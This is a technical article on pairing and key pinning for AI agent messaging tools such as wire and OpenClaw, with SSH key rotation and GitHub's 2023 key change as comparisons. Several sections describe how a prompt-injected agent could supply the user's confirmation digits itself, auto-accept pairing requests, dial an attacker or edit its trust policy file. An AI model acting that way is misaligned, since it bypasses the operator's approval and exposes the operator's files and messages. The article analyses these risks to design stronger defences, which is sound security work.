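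A setting that the agent's own account can edit won't reliably prevent any of this. It is safer to keep the pinned keys in a separate program that runs under another account and let the agent send messages only through that program.

### Pairing through an agent in `wire`

The developers of `wire` faced these problems when they let agents do the pairing. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A host application, such as Claude Desktop or Cursor, runs the model and connects it to separate programs, called servers, that provide the tools. The model chooses a tool and fills in its arguments, and the host passes the call to the server.

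The first version of `wire` offered no pairing tools over MCP, so the operator had to pair in a terminal. The threat model calls this boundary airtight for MCP hosts, but many coding agents can also run terminal commands. `wire`'s command line had a `--yes` option, meant only for tests, that skipped the confirmation.

Version 0.2 moved pairing into the chat. As slancha-wire describes it, the procedure had nine steps, here with Alice and Bob as the operators:

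1. Alice tells her agent to pair with Bob's.
2. Her agent calls `wire_pair_initiate`, which opens a session on the relay and returns a code, such as `73-2QXC4P`.
3. The agent asks Alice to give Bob the code by voice or text.
4. Bob's agent joins the session with the code and receives six digits, such as `384-217`, which both servers compute from the exchange.
5. Alice's agent asks its server about the session and receives six digits as well.
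6. It shows them to Alice and asks her to compare them with Bob's aloud, then type the digits into the chat.
7. Alice hears the digits from Bob and types them.
8. Her agent passes them to `wire_pair_confirm`. The server compares them with its own and pins Bob's key if they match. If they differ, it ends the session permanently.
9. Bob does the same on his side.

After a mismatch, Alice has to start again with a new code, so an agent can't keep trying digits until some are accepted.

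### Why typing digits is stronger than answering yes

Alice can type "yes" without calling Bob, and a misled model can supply it without asking her, because the word is the same whatever the digits are. The right digits depend on the session, and if Alice gets them from Bob, they carry information that an attacker in the middle can't change.

Suppose Mallory sits between the agents, so Alice's server has computed `384-217` and Bob's has computed `905-562`. Bob reads out his digits, Alice types them in, and her server ends the session because they don't match its own, so she doesn't have to notice the difference herself. Even if her agent showed her false digits to hide the attack, the server would still compare Bob's digits with the ones it computed.

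Step 6 weakens this protection because it puts the expected digits on Alice's screen just before she has to type them. If she is in a hurry, she can copy them without calling Bob. The program could avoid this by computing two sets of digits. Alice's screen would show the set Bob has to type, and only Bob's screen would show the set Alice has to type.

### Digits that the model fills in

Alice's agent also has the expected digits from step 5 onwards. It can pass them to `wire_pair_confirm` itself, and they will match whether or not Mallory is in the middle. The server receives only text, so it can't distinguish digits Alice typed from digits the model filled in.

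slancha-wire's threat model states this limit openly. Besides a model under prompt injection, it mentions hosts that fill the field from the previous tool's output and test modes that bypass the user. The tool's description says the digits must come from the user, but nothing enforces this. The project knew of no MCP host with a means of doing so, and it advised operators to choose one that asks users explicitly for confirmation.

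Hiding the expected digits from the model would stop a careless host or model from filling them in, since a guess would succeed only one time in a million. It wouldn't necessarily stop Mallory, who takes part in the session with Alice's server and so knows which digits it expects. She can put them in a message or web page that the model reads. The server therefore needs to get the digits from Alice through a channel the model can't write to.

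### Questions that go directly to the user

The June 2025 version of MCP already offered part of such a route through elicitation, a feature that lets a server ask the user for information in the middle of a task, typically with a form that the host displays (Model Context Protocol, *URL mode elicitation for secure out-of-band interactions*). The `wire` server declared support for that version but took the digits as an ordinary tool argument, which the model fills in.

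A form could send Alice's digits from the host to the server without passing them through the model. Forms are meant for information that isn't sensitive, and the digits don't have to be secret. But the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification lets developers design the interaction as they choose, and a host that fills in forms automatically would still defeat the check.

The November 2025 specification also has a URL mode, in which the server sends the user to a web page and the host never sees what the user enters. `wire` could have used a page on Alice's own machine. This would have removed the host from the path, but an agent that controls her browser might still fill in the page. Vercel's *MCP elicitation form vs URL mode* describes both modes as part of the 28 July 2026 version.

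The Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors with coding agents, now has the same two modes. *Elicitation stabilized* (Agent Client Protocol, 2026) announced them as stable on 24 July. According to the protocol's documentation, an "accept" answer in URL mode means only that the user agreed to open the page. A pairing program that pinned a key on receiving that answer would pin it before the user had compared anything.

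These features give developers a better place for the check than a tool argument. The server still has to trust the host or browser to ask a person.

`wire` removed the typed digits on 7 June 2026. Two days earlier, Slancha's documentation for version 0.14.2 still called them the "right call" for operators who couldn't trust the directory of agents, although the program's help text had omitted the commands since version 0.10.

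### Approving incoming requests

`wire` now relies on the operator to approve incoming requests. When Bob's agent dials Alice's name, her computer shows a notification and the request waits in a list. Her agent is supposed to show her who sent it and ask whether to accept. If she agrees, her program pins Bob's key and sends his program a token that lets it post to her mailbox.

According to Slancha's *pending_inbound_pair.rs*, versions up to 0.5.13 automatically pinned anyone who sent a request and gave them this token. A spammer could therefore work through the public directory and gain access to the mailbox of every agent listed there.

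An agent that accepts requests on its own brings the flaw back, which is why the project tells agents never to do so. The consequences can be worse than junk mail because the `wire` server's instructions also tell the model to watch its inbox from the start of every session and to answer a peer's messages without waiting for the operator. A stranger the model has accepted can therefore send text to a working agent at any moment, perhaps while the agent has access to Alice's files.

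`wire` itself does not enforce the rule. The `wire_accept` tool takes the peer's name, and the need for the operator's consent is stated only in the tool's description and the server's instructions. Slancha's claim that a prompt-injected agent "cannot auto-accept inbound trust" is therefore true only if the host requires Alice's approval before it runs the tool. The removed digits at least required a value from the session, while `wire_accept` requires only the name.

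A misled agent may not need `wire_accept` to pair with Mallory. `wire` lets models send requests freely, so the agent can dial Mallory's address and Mallory can accept. The two agents are then paired, and Mallory can write to the inbox even though Alice approved nothing.

Alice's approval also shows only that she wants the connection. A request under the name "bob" could come from anyone who registered that name first, so she has to check the key separately.

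Pilot Protocol, a network for agents, has a similar list. According to Pilot Protocol's *Trust & Handshakes*, an agent must send a signed request with a short justification before it can look up another agent's address. The other side approves or rejects the request with a command. The sender writes the justification, so if a model reviews the list, Mallory can use it to try to persuade the model.

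If two agents independently send each other requests, Pilot Protocol connects them without further approval. This is reasonable when two people have arranged the connection. But if Mallory gets Bob's agent to send her a request and sends one of her own, the protocol connects them immediately.

OpenClaw exempts its official phone apps from manual approval, as long as the metadata in the setup code matches. The owner has to list any other waiting devices and approve each by its request number. In effect, the owner approves an official app by creating the code. That works if the owner created the code deliberately and gave it to the right person, but the metadata match is weak evidence of who is holding the phone.

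| Tool | Waits for approval | Connects without further approval |
|---|---|---|
| `wire` | A request from a stranger | A newcomer with a valid invitation |
| Pilot Protocol | A request from one side | Two agents that have sent each other requests |
| OpenClaw phone pairing | An unofficial app, or metadata that doesn't match | An official app with matching metadata |

Chat is a poor place to collect these approvals if other people can write there. For example, GitLab's *Non-owner chat senders could issue device-pairing bootstrap codes* (2026) describes a flaw that let guests create OpenClaw pairing codes. A program that asks "the user" to confirm a key has the same problem in a shared chat, unless it checks which user answered.

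### Approval by a person or by policy

Human approval can help because the operator may know things the agent doesn't. Alice may remember that Bob is on holiday, or call him before she agrees. If the approval request reaches her through a channel the model doesn't control, an attacker who has fooled her agent with a prompt injection must also fool her.

This takes a lot of time with many agents. If 100 agents all have to pair with each other, there are 4,950 pairs. At 30 seconds per approval, the operators would spend about 41 hours, even if they made no phone calls. People who approve that many harmless requests will probably stop reading them. In the fingerprint experiments, participants who rarely saw attacks tended to miss more of them.

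Software makers also have a reason to remove such questions. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic recently made auto mode the default in Claude Code, its coding agent. In this mode, software decides on many actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. If hosts treat pairing as a routine action, the operator may never see the request.

The alternative is a policy that ordinary code applies. `wire` has a version of this for organisations. In Slancha's *pair_decision.rs*, the program verifies a newcomer's proof of membership and then looks up how Alice wants to treat that organisation:

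- With `auto`, it pins the newcomer's key without asking her.
- With `notify`, the default for an organisation she trusts, it asks for one approval and tells her that the organisation vouches for the newcomer.
- For everyone else, it uses the normal list of requests.

Keys accepted under the policy get a lower trust label than keys Alice approved herself. If the policy file is missing or damaged, the program trusts no organisation, according to the code Slancha published with version 0.16.0.

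A policy like this scales much better. For 100 agents, the organisation issues 100 proofs of membership, and each agent needs one entry in its policy. The policy can also protect a misled agent if the same check applies to outgoing connections. Mallory's comment on the project page might persuade the agent, but the program would refuse her key because no trusted organisation vouches for it.

But the policy needs a trust anchor, a key that Alice's program already trusts. IETF's *Channel-Bound Agent Acceptance* (draft, July 2026) says that directories, DNS and announcements from other agents only identify candidates. If a policy uses such data, the operator's side must decide beforehand which source to trust and how to authenticate it. Otherwise, the program would accept whatever organisation Mallory named.

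Several agents on one machine can rely on the operating system to establish trust. The command `wire session pair-all-local` pairs all of a user's agents at once, trusting them because they run under the same account. No person has to compare keys, but any hostile program running under that account could presumably join them.

A policy can also fail on a larger scale than a person can. If someone steals the organisation's signing key, every agent set to `auto` will admit the thief's agents without showing anyone a request. The policy file needs protection too. If Alice's agent can write to her configuration folder, a prompt injection could make it add Mallory's organisation to the file.

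Neither method determines what a peer may ask for once connected. Slancha's *Consent Design* asks who consented when one machine's agent requests work from another's, and how much authority they gave. Alice may have approved Bob's agent for questions about a shared project, but that approval doesn't establish whether her own agent should run his commands.

An organisation can reasonably use a policy to admit its own agents and send every other request to a person. Alice and Bob have no organisation to vouch for them, but they pair so rarely that a phone call is little trouble. They should enter the digits or the fingerprint in a separate program that their agents can't operate.

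## Changing, revoking and repairing a pinned key

Suppose Bob skipped the phone call, and his agent pinned Mallory's key under Alice's name. Each time the agents connect, Mallory's machine proves that it holds the matching private key, so Bob's agent shows no warning. If Alice's real key reaches Bob's agent, it won't match the pin, and the agent will treat Alice as the attacker.

A careful user who believes the warning would then keep Mallory's key, while one who carelessly deletes the old key and accepts the new one would repair the connection by accident, without learning that Mallory had been reading the messages.

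### How a false key comes to light

A fingerprint check works as well after a year as on the first day, but little in the software reminds Alice and Bob to do one. By default, the OpenSSH client doesn't print a known server's fingerprint at login. According to OpenBSD, the `VisualHostKey` setting makes the client print the fingerprint at every login, with a small picture drawn in text characters. Bob would still need to get Alice's fingerprint from her to compare the two.

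Bob can also discover the false key if his agent connects to Alice without going through Mallory. But his agent saved Mallory's address along with her key, so it will receive Alice's real key only if Bob enters Alice's address himself or gets a new string that Mallory hasn't altered. If Mallory switches her machine off, Bob sees an ordinary connection failure.

Alice can also review the devices enrolled with her gateway by running `openclaw devices list`, which shows paired devices and pending requests, according to OpenSkyNet's *devices*, a copy of OpenClaw's command reference. She can easily spot a device that nobody recognises, but if Mallory enrolled in Bob's place, the list shows one entry for Bob, as Alice expects. OpenClaw derives a device's identifier from its key's fingerprint, so Alice can ask Bob to read out the identifier on his own machine. If it differs from the one in the list,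 somebody else's machine has enrolled. If it matches, Mallory may still be relaying the connection, so Bob should also read out the gateway fingerprint that his device has pinned.

### Using the old key to introduce a new one

Alice may want to change her key for ordinary reasons, such as moving to a stronger algorithm. Her agent can use the old private key to sign a statement containing the new public key. Bob's agent checks the signature against the key it has pinned, then pins the new key in its place. Nobody has to make a phone call, and Mallory can't forge the statement without Alice's old private key.

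OpenSSH gets the same result by sending new keys over a connection that the server has authenticated with an old one. The client's setting for this is `UpdateHostKeys`, and Miller, an OpenSSH developer, describes these steps:

1. After the user has logged in, the server sends a list of all its public host keys.
2. The client compares the list with its stored keys and asks the server to prove that it holds the private keys for any new ones.
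3. The server signs the session's identifier and the new public key with each new private key.
4. The client checks the signatures and stores the new keys. It may also delete stored keys that the server no longer lists.

The administrator keeps both the old and new keys for a while, then removes the old ones. Users who connect while both are in place notice nothing, but anyone who doesn't will get the changed-key warning.

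The first design, which Miller announced in *Key rotation in OpenSSH 6.8+* (2015), lacked the proof in steps 2 and 3. Philipp Kern and Jann Horn found a way to abuse it before the release. An intruder who controlled an unimportant web server could list the public key of the company's login server as one of the web server's own. When an administrator's script later connected to the web server to change its settings, the intruder could forward the connection to the login server. The client would accept the login server's key under the web server's name, and the script would change the login server's settings instead. Miller's follow-up, *Hostkey rotation, redux* (2015), added the proof and tied it to the session so that an intruder can't reuse an old signature.

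Agents need the same proof. Without it, Alice's agent could present the public key of Carol's agent as its own, and commands that Bob meant for Alice's agent could go to Carol's.

Miller turned `UpdateHostKeys` on by default in October 2020, in the code change *upstream* (djm, 2020). It remains off by default for users who have set their own location for `known_hosts` or turned on `VerifyHostKeyDNS`. The client also ignores new keys if it authenticated the server with a certificate or the system-wide list of keys.

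None of this can correct a false first pin. Miller points out that a key learned during a session can never be more trustworthy than the key that authenticated the session. If Bob's agent has pinned Mallory's key in place of Alice's, Mallory can introduce as many new keys as she likes, and the agent will reject a statement signed with Alice's real key.

### When somebody has stolen the old key

A thief with Alice's private key can sign a statement introducing the thief's own key. Alice can sign one introducing her new key, and Bob's agent will find both signatures valid. Adding a date doesn't help, because the thief can write any date. If the agent accepts whichever statement arrives first, it may well accept the thief's, since Alice has to discover the theft before she can respond.

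An intruder on a server can also use `UpdateHostKeys` to impersonate the server later. A reader's comment under *Hostkey rotation, redux* describes an intruder who adds a host key for a few weeks, lets clients store it automatically, and then removes the traces. OpenSSH partly fixes this, because a client deletes the extra key the next time it connects to the cleaned server. Until then, the intruder can pose as the server to that client, using a key the server's administrator may not know about.

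Miller's original design let an administrator prepare for theft by generating reserve keys, announcing their public halves in advance and locking the private halves in a safe. After a theft, clients would already have the replacement. The proof of possession removed this protection. The server now needs access to every announced private key to sign for the session, so a thief who breaks in can take the reserve keys too. Miller hoped to restore the protection with proofs made in advance and tied to particular host names, but the 2026 draft still requires a signature for each session.

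Agent software could use a simpler scheme, in which Alice's first connection string includes the fingerprint of a reserve key and Bob's agent rejects any replacement key that the reserve key hasn't signed. This would work only if the string reached Bob unaltered. If Alice's current key were stolen, Bob's agent would keep accepting it until her signed replacement arrived, and a thief on the network path could hold that replacement back.

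Without a reserve key, Alice has to tell Bob about the change over a channel that doesn't depend on the stolen key.

### GitHub's new key in March 2023

GitHub had to change a pinned key for all its users at once. Programmers use SSH to exchange code with the site, and in March 2023 the company discovered that its private RSA host key had briefly appeared in a public repository. According to GitHub's *We updated our RSA SSH host key* (2023), the company had no reason to believe anyone had abused the key, but replaced it at about 05:00 UTC on 24 March. Some users could have seen the new key from about 02:30, while GitHub was preparing the change.

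Anyone whose client had stored the RSA key then saw OpenSSH's changed-key warning. Users of GitHub's ECDSA or Ed25519 keys saw no warning because those keys hadn't changed. Gradual rotation with `UpdateHostKeys` was unsuitable because it would have kept the exposed key in use during the changeover.

The Perl developer Dave Mitchell wrote to the developers' mailing list that he could "fix" the problem by deleting the stored key, but asked whether GitHub had really changed its key or this was a man-in-the-middle attack. Mottram (2023), in *Re: github changed ssh key?*, confirmed the change and linked to GitHub's announcement. This is how the check should work, because neither the mailing list nor GitHub's website depended on the SSH key. Mitchell's caution may not have been typical. Gutmann's inquiry suggests that many users would simply have deleted the key.

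GitHub published the new fingerprint and two commands. The first deleted the stored keys for `github.com`, and the second downloaded the current keys from GitHub's website over an encrypted connection, so that web certificate authorities vouched for them. A user who ran only the first command and then typed "yes" to accept the key offered was back to trust on first use, on a day when users expected an unfamiliar key from GitHub.

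Deleting the old key also mattered because anyone who had copied it while it was exposed could have impersonated GitHub to clients that still trusted it. Those clients would have accepted the impostor without a warning but shown one for the real server. GitHub couldn't remove the key from its users' machines. OpenSSH can refuse keys listed in a file of revoked keys, but each user or administrator has to maintain that file.

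Unattended programs had nobody to read the announcement. In *GitHub's new rsa ssh host-key* (2023), a thread among users of the laboratory control software EPICS, one person reported getting more than 100 emails about failed build jobs. Some jobs on GitHub's automation service could also fail, because a component that downloads code contained the old key. GitHub updated the component, but users who had locked it to an exact version as a precaution had to change their settings themselves.

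### Invitations, credentials and pins

When Alice wants to end a connection, she may have three things to revoke, and revoking one can leave the others working.

| What she revokes | What this stops | What can still work |
|---|---|---|
| The invitation | New enrolments with it | Devices and peers that have already used it |
| The lasting credential | Access to her gateway or mailbox with it | The pinned key, which her agent still accepts as genuine |
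| The pinned key | Her agent's acceptance of messages signed with it | A bearer token that the peer already has |

Cancelling a leaked OpenClaw join code doesn't disconnect a machine that has already used it. According to OpenClaw, Alice has to remove that machine by running `openclaw devices remove` with its identifier.

OpenClaw can also replace or revoke a device's token without removing the device. Replacing the token is useful if a copy has leaked, but Alice should remove a device that should never have enrolled, because otherwise it stays paired. OpenClaw requires pairing permission to replace or revoke any token, and also administrative access if the token belongs to a node, so an ordinary node can't renew its own token. Removing the device leaves any false gateway key on Bob's machine, and only he can delete it.

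The first version of the messaging tool `wire` had no key rotation. Its threat model advises operators worried about an old key leaking to create a new identity from time to time, with a name such as `paul-2026-q2`, and pair with everyone again. The planned fix was a message revoking the old key, signed with the new one. A recipient would accept it only after pinning the new key separately, so a thief with the old key couldn't use it to introduce another. slancha-wire's *wire protocol* assigns numbers to messages for adding and revoking keys, and tells programs to reject any key marked inactive.

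Removing a peer in `wire` was also incomplete. `wire forget-peer` deletes the peer's key and mailbox details from Alice's machine, but the peer still has the token for her mailbox. The relay checks only the token, so it keeps accepting that peer's messages. Alice's program rejects them, but they take up space on the relay's disk. slancha-wire calculates that a hostile peer could send about 220 gigabytes a day, enough to fill the disk and cut off everyone else who uses the relay.

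The same token also opens the mailbox for reading, so a peer that Alice has forgotten could keep reading what her other peers send her. The protocol description published with version 0.14.1 still uses one token for both purposes.

To shut the peer out, Alice has to run `wire rotate-slot`, which creates a new mailbox with a new token and abandons the old one. The program announces the new mailbox to her peers in a signed message. She should forget the hostile peer first, so that her program no longer counts it among the peers to keep. Replacing the mailbox also stops old invitation links from working, because each link carries the address and token of the mailbox that existed when Alice made it, according to slancha-wire's *Invite-URL pair flow*.

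In version 0.16.0, Slancha's program can look up Alice's new mailbox when a message to the old one fails, but it can't get the new token that way, so each of her other peers has to pair with her again. The developers had proposed a separate token for each peer, which Alice could revoke without affecting the others.

A peer that Alice has forgotten may also return through an organisation she trusts, if her policy accepts its members automatically. wire's *Module blocklist* describes a later command, `wire block-peer`, that prevents this for a named identifier. Blocking the operator's identifier would be more useful than blocking a single session's, because the peer can come back under another session's identifier.

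### Repairing a bad handoff

If Alice and Bob suspect that Mallory interfered with their first connection, they should work through these steps in order:

1. **Stop both agents and copy their connection records.** Mallory may be sending commands at that moment. The records contain the fingerprints and addresses that show what happened, and later steps delete them.
2. **Compare fingerprints in both directions over an independent channel.** Each person reads out the fingerprint of their own agent's key, and the other compares it with the stored one. Mallory may have deceived only one side. Bob should also check the pinned gateway certificate if he uses OpenClaw.
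3. **Cancel unused invitations and pending requests.** If Alice removed Mallory's device first, Mallory could use a remaining invitation to enrol again.
4. **Revoke the access that Mallory already has.** In OpenClaw, Alice removes Mallory's device and any other device that nobody can account for, because an intruder with enough access may have added more. If an old setup code contained the shared gateway secret, she changes that too. In `wire`, she forgets the peer and then replaces the mailbox.
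5. **Delete the false key and address on Bob's machine.** With the false key in place, his agent would reject Alice's real one. With the false address, it would return to Mallory's machine.
6. **Replace anything Mallory could have copied.** If she could run commands on a machine or read its files, its owner should reinstall it, create a new key pair, and change the passwords and access keys stored there. This has to come before the new pairing, because a stolen key would pass every fingerprint check.
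7. **Find out how Mallory altered the string, or send the next one by another route.** Malware that changed the first string on Bob's clipboard can change the second one too.
8. **Pair again with a new string and a new token.** Mallory has seen the old token. Alice and Bob compare the complete fingerprints before Bob's agent sends the new token, and Alice checks Bob's key before she grants any permissions.
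9. **Contact everyone else who holds a replaced key or token.** Alice should give them her new fingerprint by phone or in person. If Mallory may have copied the old private key, a message signed with it proves nothing.
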